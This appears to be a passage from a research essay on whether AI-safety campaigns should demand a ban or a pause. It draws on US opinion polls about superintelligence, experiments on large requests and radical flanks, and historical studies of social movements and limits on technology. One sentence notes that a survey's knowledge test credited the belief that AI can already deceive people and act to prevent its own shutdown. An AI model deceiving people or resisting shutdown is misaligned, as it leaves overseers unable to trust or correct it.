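AIPI's figures for smaller groups need more caution. It recruited people from opt-in web panels, and 73% of its voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Other pollsters have found the reverse. AP-NORC reported more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. In The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which covers an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, against 53% of those aged 40 and over. Fox News' *Voters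 say go slow on AI development* also found younger voters more in favor of a slower pace. The questions differ, but AIPI's panel may have included some unusual young people. That would not reverse a result as lopsided as 66% to 21%, which also agrees with Quinnipiac's and CBS's findings that slowing is more popular than stopping.

### "Never" and "not yet"

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, a survey of 2,000 adults conducted by the firm Bryson Gillette. Of those surveyed, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe.

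People rated each approach separately and could support as many as they liked. The two shares add up to 137%, so at least 37% must have supported both a pause, which stops development, and slow, regulated development, which lets it continue. Many respondents presumably meant that either would be better than the present course. The 64% therefore measures how many people would tolerate a pause. It doesn't show that they would choose one over regulation, and AIPI's results suggest that most would not.

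Press reports attach the figure of 64% sometimes to a pause and sometimes to superintelligence. Both are correct, because two different questions in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) produced the same total. The survey found that 64% of adults supported an immediate pause and that 64% were "not bought in" to superhuman AI, which it described as far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The second figure combines the 30% who said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI with the about 34% who would allow it once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable.

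FLI's press release, written by Hardin, presented the whole 64% as wanting scientific agreement on safety first, but nearly half of them had said never. About three in ten adults agreed with something like the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose, and about one in three with something closer to FLI's conditional prohibition. A campaign with the conditional demand might win support from both groups, since people who want a permanent ban would probably accept a long one.

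Support also depended on which systems a ban would cover. Bryson Gillette asked about "expert-level" AI, meaning autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Only 17% said that nobody should ever develop it, and another 40% wanted a halt until it was proven controllable and safe. The share who said "never" was nearly twice as large for superhuman AI, the more powerful and more distant technology. This could become a problem for the Sanders-Casar bill, because one of its definitions covers systems that "match" human performance, and voters may be less willing to ban those than superhuman ones.

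Few respondents probably had firm opinions about these categories before the survey. The interviewers described each kind of AI and asked people to rate lists of benefits, such as curing diseases, and risks, including human extinction. That was reasonably balanced, but it meant that respondents had just spent several minutes thinking about the subject when they answered, unlike a voter who sees a headline about superintelligence.

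FLI also says that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. Among the highest scorers on the survey's knowledge test, 72% did not support superhuman AI, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. But the test gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Anyone who believes this has reason to be cautious, so the test may measure worry as well as knowledge.

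A year later, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters a simpler question, and 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Because the questions differed, this result does not show that opposition fell from 64% or almost doubled from the 30% who said "never". Someone who would accept superintelligence once it was safe might well say she opposed companies building it. The 58% may also include some people who would trust a government laboratory, since the question specified companies.

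Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (10 September 2026) reports still higher support. The bill also includes a temporary pause, so this figure cannot be compared directly with the 30% who would never allow superhuman AI.

### How the question changes the answer

The table below compares results for similar policies, each of which withholds something until its safety or controllability has been examined or shown. One result comes from Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for a progressive advocacy group.

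| Policy | How the pollster asked | Support | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can demonstrate control | Agree or disagree | 82% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
| Proof of safety before public release | Yes or no | 76% | Demand Progress, October 2025 |
| Immediate pause until safety is proven | Rated separately, among several approaches | 64% | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 |
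| Temporary ban on more powerful systems until research proves them safe | Choice against no regulation | 63% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
| Stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated | One of four options | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| Temporary ban on more powerful systems until research proves them safe | Choice against mandatory standards | 21% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |

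Support varies partly because the proposals differ in scope. Demand Progress asked about releasing systems to the public, so a company could still build them. But AIPI described its ban in almost the same words both times, and support still differed by 42 points depending on the alternative respondents were offered. When AIPI changed the alternative in a question about banning local data centres, support fell less, from 57% to 38%.

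In the same AIPI survey, 82% of voters agreed with forbidding smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it, but about four-fifths did not choose a ban. Politicians on either side could accurately cite the survey, although the ban covered more systems than the statement that 82% agreed with. A sponsor's sympathies don't reliably predict the result either, since the lowest figure in the table comes from an organisation that wants AI to develop more cautiously.

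Agreement bias probably inflates the 82%. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them, particularly if they have no settled opinion. AIPI presented three statements with no opposing argument, and 82% to 86% of people agreed with each, while only 6% to 8% disagreed. When it asked about three oversight proposals and gave arguments for and against each, 59% to 71% supported them and 13% to 23% opposed them. The proposals differed from the statements, so agreement bias can't account for the whole gap.

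FLI's survey contains another hint of the same bias. Among people with the lowest knowledge scores, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach, but support for unrestricted development was also unusually high, at 39%. Some of these people may have approved of most of what they read, though the two results could also come from different people with opposite views. To check, a pollster could show half the sample a statement in favour of a pause and the other half a statement against one. If large shares of both halves agreed, the headline figure would overstate support for a pause.

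An "until proven safe" clause also raises support by letting people with very different expectations agree. One respondent may think a few months of testing would settle the matter, and another that no proof will ever be possible. Both can support the pause, but they would disagree about when it should end. Quinnipiac's wording sets a lower bar, because scientists might be able to evaluate a system's safety long before they could prove it safe. A campaign that relies on such polls has majority support for starting a halt, but it can't assume that the same majority would support continuing it after companies announced that their models had passed a test.

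The word "ban" may put some people off because it sounds permanent, even when the policy is not. None of the comparisons above isolates the word's effect, because the policies and the alternatives change along with the label. A better test would give two random groups the same policy, called a ban in one version and a pause in the other. A proposal called a ban can still win majority support. The University of Maryland found that 74% of Americans favoured working towards a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Respondents answered after reading arguments on both sides, and majorities had found the arguments against a treaty convincing. However, that treaty would cover only one kind of weapon, while AIPI's ban would have covered every more powerful AI system, including the useful ones.

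Some polls ask about caution in general without naming a policy. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. In a 2023 YouGov poll for AIPI, 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Such results show that competition with China has not persuaded most voters to accept a race, but a supporter of annual safety reports and a supporter of a permanent ban could both give the careful answer.

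### Agreement without action

All these polls are of Americans, so they don't measure opinion in China or Europe, which would matter a great deal for a treaty. Even within the United States, a majority in a poll may have little influence if its members don't act on their opinion.

One reason is that people can be worried but feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to reporters about the AP-NORC poll, expected self-driving trucks to threaten his job and mentioned the robots in *Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", he said. A pollster would count him as concerned, but he doesn't sound likely to join a march.

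The strength of people's fears is also uncertain. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. When ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked people to rate the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, 33% called it high. The smaller percentages are probably a better guide to how many people might give up an evening to support limits on AI, but even they represent far more people than have attended any AI protest.

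Voting takes less effort than protesting, but people can vote on AI only if they see a difference between the candidates on it. AP-NORC found that few Americans thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI. Just before the November 2026 midterms, Mousicos suggested that fears about AI could influence the result. Many of the 58% who opposed superintelligence may have cared more about prices or healthcare when they chose a candidate. In AIPI's survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, which doesn't mean they would vote on it themselves.

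Polls also don't show whether supporters of a ban are more active than supporters of standards, which the result of the worked example depended on. The fifth of voters who still chose a ban when AIPI offered them standards could be the most committed people in the sample, or they could be people who dislike AI but will never do anything about it. To find out, researchers would have to follow respondents after the poll and record who wrote to a representative, gave money or went to a protest.

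## Experiments on large requests, radical groups and AI messages

A campaigner who asks for a ban in the hope of settling for a pause is assuming that people who refuse a large request become more willing to grant a smaller one. Psychologists have tested that theory with small favours since the 1970s, and more recently have tested whether a radical group makes a moderate one more popular. A radical group's tactics seem to increase support for its moderate allies a little, but its demands don't seem to, and those demands considerably reduce support for the radical group itself. These experiments mostly measure what people say they support or would do, and none tested limits on AI of different sizes.

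### Large and small favours

In 1975 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues sent research assistants around a university campus, posing as staff from a juvenile detention centre. They asked passers-by to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for a day without pay, and 83% refused, according to *The Door in the Face Technique*, from the Program on Negotiation, a research centre at Harvard. The assistants asked other passers-by first to counsel a young offender for two hours a week for at least two years, and then to help with the zoo trip. Everyone refused the larger request, but half agreed to the zoo trip.

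Each group had only about two dozen people, but the result has been replicated. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* Their compliance rates were similar to Cialdini's, according to FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, an entry in a database of replications.

Cialdini thought that people feel they should return a concession, so when the assistant gives up the large request, the passer-by gives something up too. In a second experiment, the advantage disappeared when a different person made the smaller request. A campaign group that lowers its own demand from a ban to a pause has made a concession, but a moderate group has not made one just because a radical group demands more. If radical groups do help moderate ones, it must be for some other reason.

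The technique also increases verbal agreement more than action. A review of the research, reported by Medical Xpress (2012), found that people who had refused a large request often agreed to a smaller one but were much less likely to hand over the money. Asking first for a ban might therefore increase agreement with a pause without bringing in many more donations or marchers.

The opposite approach is to start with a small request. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked householders in California to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. Of those who had received no earlier request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had already accepted a small sign on the same subject. Later analyses that pooled many studies found a much weaker effect on average. The usual explanation is that a small task commits people, so they then take on a larger one that fits with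 it. *Enhancing field GP engagement in hospital-based studies* describes an attempt to get family doctors to complete a longer form by first giving them a short opinion questionnaire.

The two techniques don't contradict each other, since one needs the first request to be refused and the other needs it to be accepted. Both sets of researchers compared different ways of leading up to the same final request. Their results may help a campaign that has already decided to seek a pause choose whether to ask first for a ban or for safety standards, but they don't show whether a pause is the right goal.

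### Why a policy demand is different

Asking someone for a favour is much more personal than asking them to support a policy. *The Role of the Face Itself in the Face Effect* reports one field study and two laboratory experiments on why people find it hard to refuse someone in front of them. People comply partly because they imagine how the other person's face will react, and the effect is weaker if that face shows little expression. A voter who reads about a proposed ban on superintelligence can reject it without disappointing anybody.

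Cialdini's passers-by were also asked to give up a day of their own time, while most people who support a pause expect the burden to fall on AI companies. Nobody argued against the zoo trip when the research assistant proposed it, but a company that opposes a pause can lobby against it for months and keep quoting the campaign's original demand for a ban.

The door-in-the-face technique could also become less effective over time if people detect it, according to the Program on Negotiation. A national campaign has to explain its strategy to thousands of volunteers, so its opponents will probably learn of any plan to settle for less. In SPSP's *Do social psychology findings persist over time?*, the researchers who repeated Cialdini's study mention that fundraisers and salespeople use the technique, but they usually deal with one person at a time.

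The nearest political equivalent is probably a private meeting between a campaigner and a legislator. The campaigner can ask for a ban and, when the legislator refuses, immediately suggest a safety-testing bill. Even then, the legislator might agree in the meeting and later vote against the bill.

### Radical demands and radical tactics

Radical groups usually demand more than moderate ones and also behave more disruptively, so it is hard to tell which difference affects public opinion. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, separated the two in two online experiments.

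The first experiment had 1,116 participants, with equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Each person read one of four randomly assigned descriptions of an animal rights group. The group wanted either better conditions on factory farms and less meat-eating, or a complete end to the human use of animal products. Its activists either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat lorries and, in some cases, called for violence against farmers.

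After rating this group, everyone read the same description of a second group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, which held peaceful demonstrations to raise awareness. So any systematic difference in ratings of the second group must have come from what people had read about the first.

The second experiment, with 1,656 people, followed the same steps with climate change as the issue. Depending on the version, the first group wanted to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. In the radical-tactics versions, its activists damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The second group was again peaceful and the same for everyone, and the table gives average support for it.

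| First group's tactics | First group's demand | Support for the moderate animal group (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | Moderate | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Peaceful | Radical | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical | Moderate | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical | Radical | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment. Both gains are real but small, at about 0.14 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Radical demands made no statistically detectable difference to support in either experiment.

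The two peaceful rows are the most relevant to AI, since most campaigners for a pause or a ban march and lobby peacefully. In both experiments, support for the moderate group was slightly higher when the other peaceful group made the radical demand, but chance could easily produce differences of that size. If the four groups in the climate experiment were equally large, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 5.5. The results give little reason to expect that calls for a ban will make safety standards more popular, and they don't suggest that such calls do much harm to moderate groups.

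The radical demand did reduce support for the group that made it. In the animal experiment, that group's average support was 2.53 on the seven-point scale, compared with 4.46 for the group with the moderate demand. Radical tactics, which included blood, blockades and calls for violence, lowered support from 3.94 to 2.99, about half the drop caused by demanding that everyone give up animal products. In the climate experiment, the radical demand also made people less willing to sign the group's petition or attend its events.

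This is evidence against the idea that maximal demands mobilise the general public. They may still mobilise a committed minority, because an average can fall even while a few people become keener. In the worked example with invented numbers, the ban won more activists because 2 people in 100 acted for it, and we can't infer much about those two from average willingness on a 100-point scale.

A ban on superintelligence might also put off fewer people than a demand to end the use of animal products, or to end the use of fossil fuels within a year, because it would probably require people to change less. Those two demands would change what almost every participant ate or how they got to work.

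Simpson and colleagues suspect that tactics matter more than aims to moderate groups because the public trusts actions more than carefully written statements. Another possible reason is that neither moderate group asked for a particular law. One raised awareness of cruelty, and the other taught people about climate science and lobbied for action in general. But Holly Elmore expected calls for a pause to make milder AI rules look moderate, and an experiment to test this would need a moderate group that proposes such rules.

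The experiments may also have exaggerated the benefit of radical tactics. People read about the two groups one after the other, which made the contrast easy to see, and no opponent told them that the groups were the same. An AI company could tell voters that people who want safety tests and people who want a ban are part of one campaign.

### When the moderates also want a ban

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, tested violence more directly. Their participants read an invented newspaper article about two environmental groups that were both peaceful, both violent, or one of each. The researchers compared support for the same peaceful group when the other group was peaceful and when it was violent. They measured support as intentions to protest, donate or share posts, which are closer to mobilisation than agreement is, though participants did not have to act on them.

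In the British experiment, 485 people learned about two groups that opposed a fictional university's decision to serve less sustainable food. Support for the peaceful group rose from 3.36 to 4.12 on a seven-point scale when the other group harassed people and injured a security guard. This increase was half a standard deviation, much more than Simpson and colleagues found.

The American experiment, with 455 people, produced a weaker result. Support for the peaceful group rose only from 3.56 to 3.83, which could be due to chance, although it clearly rose among people who already sympathised with environmental causes. Support for the violent group was lower when the other group was peaceful (1.91) than when both were violent (2.70). Unlike the article in the other experiment, the American article said the two groups had split over tactics. This may have made it harder for readers to see the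 peaceful group as separate, though Dasch and colleagues did not test this.

The American movement was campaigning for a ban on fracking, so its "moderate" group was moderate only in its methods. An AI group that marches peacefully for a permanent ban could also be called moderate in this sense. A finding that radicals help moderates therefore doesn't necessarily favour narrow demands.

Newer experiments also suggest that disruptive protest mainly turns people against the activists themselves. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian psychology students and 511 British adults. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded and spray-painted property. The extreme tactics could reduce support for the activists, but the studies found no evidence that they reduced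 support for the wider climate movement.

### The motorway blockade

The experiments used invented groups or short descriptions, so they don't show whether the same thing happens in a real campaign. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, studied a real campaign in November 2022, when the British climate group Just Stop Oil planned to disrupt the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. The researchers knew the dates beforehand, so they had the polling firm YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of the same people afterwards.

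Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil between the two surveys also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later published the research in a scientific journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). Brent Simpson also led the 2022 experiments, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

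The surveys are weaker evidence of cause than an experiment, because the researchers could not choose who heard about the protests. Everyone in Britain could follow the protests, and no similar group had been kept from the news. The COP27 climate summit also ran from 6 to 18 November, almost the whole period between the surveys. Someone who read more climate news that fortnight might have learned about Just Stop Oil and warmed to Friends of the Earth without the first causing the second.

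Social Change Lab argues that if general climate news explained the result, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil should also have become more supportive of climate policies, and they did not. This only partly rules out the explanation, because reading more about climate groups could change someone's view of Friends of the Earth without changing their opinion of policy. Asking about the two organisations together in the survey may also have created some of the effect by prompting people to compare them.

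Even if the protests caused the whole increase, that would be little evidence about maximal demands, because Just Stop Oil used radical tactics to press a fairly narrow demand. It wanted the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects, a policy that would have let existing fields keep producing.

Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, surveyed 250 people in July 2023. They found that 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. The sample was not representative, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The group's name probably added to the confusion, because it sounds like a demand to stop using oil at once.

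Press coverage probably made the confusion worse. In April 2022, 19 of the 27 Guardian articles that mentioned Just Stop Oil stated its demand clearly. In June 2023, only 2 of 34 did, and most of the others covered topics such as policing or the group's links to the Labour Party. The Guardian was one of the more sympathetic newspapers. An AI group that chooses a narrow demand to attract moderate supporters could lose that advantage if the press focuses on its protests instead of the demand.

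Just Stop Oil got people talking about oil and gas licences. Berglund and colleagues found that newspapers wrote more about the licences when they wrote more about the group, except in months when its protests dominated coverage. Yet between May and July 2023, the public went from favouring a ban on new licences to opposing one, then favoured a ban again by February 2025. The researchers attribute the temporary change mostly to the government's arguments about energy security, because it came mainly from Conservative voters and few people knew what the protesters wanted.

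### The reason for a limit and its size

Campaigners also have to choose which reason to give for limiting AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and people picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

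Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most parts of the population. Among people aged 18 to 24, they came fourth.

The method is good at ranking messages, because people can't call them all persuasive. But a ranking doesn't measure how many people each message would persuade, so extinction could come last and still persuade many people to sign a petition. The participants also only predicted what they would do. In separate focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected political action with the risk to their own work, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

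The wording of individual messages also mattered. One line about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real lowered the score of the whole mental-health theme. Each theme had three messages, so a better sentence about extinction might have raised that theme's score, though probably not enough to overtake jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to imagine a danger they have never experienced, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for this about AI.

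The study varied the reason for limiting AI but not the size of the limit, so it can't show that people prefer narrow demands. The same concern can lead to a small or a large demand. A campaigner worried about extinction can ask for annual safety reports or a permanent ban, and one worried about jobs can ask for retraining or a freeze on all AI development.

People's reason for joining a campaign may still affect which concessions satisfy them. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and teenage suicide will lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which could also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. But they concede that such campaigns could stall at measures such as age restrictions on chatbots. Parents who had joined to protect their children might reasonably stop campaigning once those restrictions were in place.

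### An experiment that would vary the demand

A direct test would give random groups of people the same appeal from the same organisation and change only the demand. One group would read a demand for mandatory safety standards, another for a six-month pause, another for a pause until scientists agree that development is safe, and another for a permanent ban. Half of each group would read about jobs and half about extinction, to separate the effect of the reason from the effect of the demand. The researchers would ask whether people agreed, then offer them a real petition to sign, a chance to donate part of their payment and a place at a local meeting, and record who turned up. Afterwards, they could show everyone a second organisation's proposal for safety standards, to see whether reading the demand for a ban had made it look more reasonable.

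Such an experiment would have to be very large, because so few people act. In the worked example, 1.8% of the public acted for a pause and 2.0% for a ban. Researchers would need about 73,000 people for each demand to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. A paid survey of that size would be expensive. A campaign with a big mailing list could run the experiment cheaply by sending different versions of the same e-mail, but the result would apply only to people who had already signed up.

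## Comparisons across many movements

Experiments can measure how a demand changes people's opinion of a campaign, but not whether a government or company gives in. Sociologists have studied that by comparing the records of many past campaigns. Their data mostly cover what groups won, and sometimes how many people took part, but not how many people agreed with them. In the best-known comparison, American groups that tried to remove their opponents hardly ever won anything, while most groups with more limited aims did. This is good evidence against demanding an opponent's removal, but few AI campaigners make such a sweeping demand.

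### Gamson's 53 groups

William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) traces the histories of 53 American "challenging groups" active between 1800 and 1945. According to a textbook chapter, *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, Gamson selected them at random from the hundreds that existed in that period. This was better than studying only famous movements because a random sample includes groups that most people have forgotten, but it could not include a group that collapsed within weeks and left no records.

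Gamson classified the groups by whether they wanted to displace their opponents and whether they pursued one issue or several. Workers who want their boss fired, rather than a pay rise, want to displace an opponent.

Gamson used two measures of success. A group won acceptance if its opponent came to treat it as a valid representative of legitimate interests. It won new advantages if the people it spoke for gained benefits during the campaign or its aftermath. Gamson called acceptance without new advantages co-optation. This would happen if an AI company gave PauseAI a seat on an advisory panel but went on training models as before. He called new advantages without acceptance pre-emption, which would happen if Congress passed a safety law but refused to deal with the group that had asked for it.

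Overall, 58% of the groups won acceptance, new advantages or both. Of the 37 groups that did not seek to displace their opponent, 23 won acceptance and 25 won new advantages. Of the 16 that did seek to displace their opponent, 2 won acceptance and 1 won new advantages. Even with so few groups, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Single-issue groups also did better than groups with several issues, according to Giugni's 1994 review of the research, *The outcomes of social movements*.

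The worked example with invented numbers multiplied a demand's chance of success by its depth. In Gamson's figures, groups that did not seek to displace their opponents were about 11 times as likely to win new advantages as groups that did. By the same calculation, displacing an opponent would have to be worth about 11 times as much to be the better choice, as some revolutionaries presumably believed it was.

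But these rates don't measure how much each group won, and a group can change a good deal without getting what it asked for. The textbook chapter describes the Townsend Movement, which began in 1934 and demanded $200 a month for every American aged 60 or over. It never got that, but it influenced the passage of the Social Security Act in 1935, which gave financial help to the elderly. The Depression was already a strong reason to help the elderly, so it is hard to know how much of the Act to credit to the movement. If the movement deserves the credit, this is an example of a government refusing a large demand and conceding a smaller one. In the worked example, a concession of that kind was enough to put the ban ahead.

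### Displacing a company and banning a technology

A maximal demand does not necessarily displace anyone. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, OpenAI and its rivals could stay in business and sell other products, which in Gamson's scheme looks more like changing a law than replacing an opponent. Executives who think their company has no future without superintelligence might disagree, and two researchers could reasonably classify the bill differently. A demand to close the AI companies would clearly count as displacement, unlike a demand for safety standards.

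A demand can address a single issue and still be maximal. A permanent ban on superintelligence is one issue, while the Pro-Human AI Declaration covers several. Gamson's result for single-issue groups might therefore favour the ban over the milder package.

### What survived the reanalyses

Gamson published his full dataset, and other sociologists soon used it to check his conclusions. Steedly and Foley (1979) analysed it with statistical methods that consider several factors at once. According to Giugni's summary of their results, success was most closely related to goals that did not displace the opponent, followed by the number of allies, the absence of internal splits, specific and limited goals, and willingness to use sanctions.

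Jack Goldstone's 1980 reanalysis was the most serious challenge to Gamson's conclusions. He found that a group's organisation and tactics affected neither whether it succeeded nor when. He thought national crises mattered much more. If so, a campaign might do best to survive until a crisis comes and have a demand ready. But he mainly criticised Gamson's conclusions about how groups organise and behave, and less those about what they ask for.

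Frey, Dietz and Kalof (1992) ran their analysis on three versions of the data: Gamson's original, one with Goldstone's suggested changes, and one with their own changes. They measured success only by new advantages. Groups did better if they did not seek to displace their opponent and did not split into factions.

The finding about displacement therefore held even when the researchers accepted Goldstone's changes. The single-issue finding is less secure. Steedly and Foley's "specific and limited goals" come close to it but ranked fourth, and Giugni lists nothing similar among the main results of Frey and colleagues.

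All these researchers reused the same 53 groups, so better statistics could not correct problems with the sample, such as its large proportion of trade unions. A union that wants higher pay needs the employer to stay in business, so it has little reason to seek displacement. Some of the gap in success may therefore reflect a difference between unions and political movements.

*The Outcomes of Social Movements* describes another reanalysis, by Mirowsky and Ross, which found that support from outsiders helped groups unless they wanted a revolution or to displace their opponent. With only one or two successes among 16 groups, the data could easily miss a real benefit from allies, so the finding doesn't establish that endorsements don't help a maximal campaign.

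A further criticism, which Giugni attributes to Morris Zelditch, is that one group's success may depend on another's. The textbook chapter gives the example of the NAACP, an established civil rights organisation that white authorities in the Deep South considered too radical to tolerate in the 1950s. After newer groups began holding sit-ins in the early 1960s, the NAACP looked moderate, and contributions to it increased tenfold over several years. A study that scores each group separately would not count this as a success for the newer groups. However, these groups differed from the NAACP largely in their tactics, so the example doesn't contradict the experiments in which radical demands did little for moderate groups.

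### Stronger opponents

Groups that ask for more usually face stronger opposition, which makes Gamson's results difficult to interpret. Some of that opposition is a reaction to the demand itself, and is therefore a disadvantage of asking for more. An employer can accept a pay rise, for example, but will fight much harder to prevent his own dismissal.

But some opponents are stronger than others before a campaign makes any demands. Workers have little reason to want their employer gone if he negotiates, whereas they may conclude that only removing him will help if he sends in armed guards. In that case, the employer's hostility causes both the large demand and its failure, and a smaller demand would have failed too.

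A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 100 groups face flexible opponents, who give in 70% of the time whatever the demand, and 100 face stubborn opponents, who give in 10% of the time. Of the groups with flexible opponents, 80 make small demands and the rest make large ones. Of those with stubborn opponents, only 20 make small demands. Small demands will then succeed 58% of the time and large ones 22%, even though the size of the demand never affects whether an opponent gives in.

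Gamson's gap for new advantages was about 60 points, so differences between opponents would have to be very large to explain all of it. These differences should matter less when comparing AI campaigns, because groups that want standards and groups that want a ban mostly face the same companies and governments.

### Removing a regime

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found much higher success rates in their study of "maximalist" campaigns between 1900 and 2006, which sought to remove a regime or end an occupation. According to the website Resilience, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

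That 53% is not comparable with the 6% of Gamson's displacing groups that won new advantages, because Gamson sampled organisations, including small ones, while Chenoweth and Stephan counted only campaigns that had already attracted at least 1,000 people. That threshold excluded many attempts that failed before reaching that size.

The greater difficulty is that every campaign in their data made maximal demands, so there were no narrow demands for comparison. The data may help people who have already decided to remove a dictator choose between peaceful and violent methods, but can't show whether a campaign would have done better by asking for less. None of the campaigns aimed to limit a technology.

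Chenoweth also observed that campaigns had succeeded when at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at their peak. Activists have applied this "3.5% rule" well beyond its original setting. Extinction Rebellion, a British climate group, used it in its strategy documents. But according to Resilience, researchers have found at least two exceptions, and the rule is based mainly on campaigns against regimes in the Global South.

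In the United States, 3.5% of the population is about 12 million people. The July march in San Francisco drew a few hundred. The rule is also about active participation, so majority support in a poll doesn't meet it.

Even 12 million marchers might not stop AI development, because companies and regimes depend on different things. A dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to obey him, and some may refuse when their own neighbours are in the crowd. An AI company needs engineers, chips and investors, and a march interrupts none of these unless employees join in. But a campaign may need far fewer than 12 million marchers, since elected legislatures often pass laws that few people have marched for. Success is also harder to judge than when the goal is to remove a dictator, because a government can grant a pause with exemptions and lift it a year later.

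### Guesses about past limits on technology

*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) looked directly at limits on technology. Harrison chose cases partly for their resemblance to AI in who was developing the technology, how much money or military power was at stake, and why people wanted to stop it. He then estimated how much protest had changed the chance of each limit. For example, if he thought a government had a 30% chance of acting without protests and a 50% chance with them, the effect would be 20 percentage points.

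| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Specific emissions cuts in British climate policy, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to new approvals of genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Ronald Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
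| Germany's phase-out of nuclear power | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Nuclear treaties that followed Reagan's change of policy | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

These are one person's judgements after a few hours' reading on each case. Harrison was open about this, invited corrections and disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests. Other people could read the same histories and choose different numbers. In September 2011, for instance, the SPICE team postponed a test of equipment for spraying particles into the stratosphere. Later that day, campaigners published an open letter against it that more than 50 organisations eventually signed. The team had postponed the test partly because it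 expected such opposition, but it was also worried about a patent application by some of its engineers, and the lead scientist cited that conflict of interest when the project was cancelled. Ranges of 10 to 30 points and 0 to 10 points are both reasonable guesses here.

Harrison also corrected a mistake in his original definition after a reader pointed it out. He had subtracted each limit's chance without protests from 100%, as if protest had made the limit certain. If protest had raised the chance from 50% to 70%, this method would have given an effect of 50 percentage points instead of 20.

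The larger problem is that he chose cases in which someone did limit the technology and left out movements that protested for years and got nothing, so the list can't show how often protest works. Another reader worried that the list might also omit protests that succeeded quickly, since people may forget them and later assume that the technology was never going to work.

Readers also disagreed about the comparison with AI. One argued that no company in these cases had been willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. Harrison replied that energy companies in Germany also had a lot to lose, since extending the lives of nuclear plants would have earned them about €73 billion in extra profit. Another reader noted that countries already had most of these technologies when they limited them. The geoengineering experiments are closer to superintelligence in that respect, but universities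 ran them, and Harrison thinks universities are more sensitive to public pressure than large companies that have already invested money.

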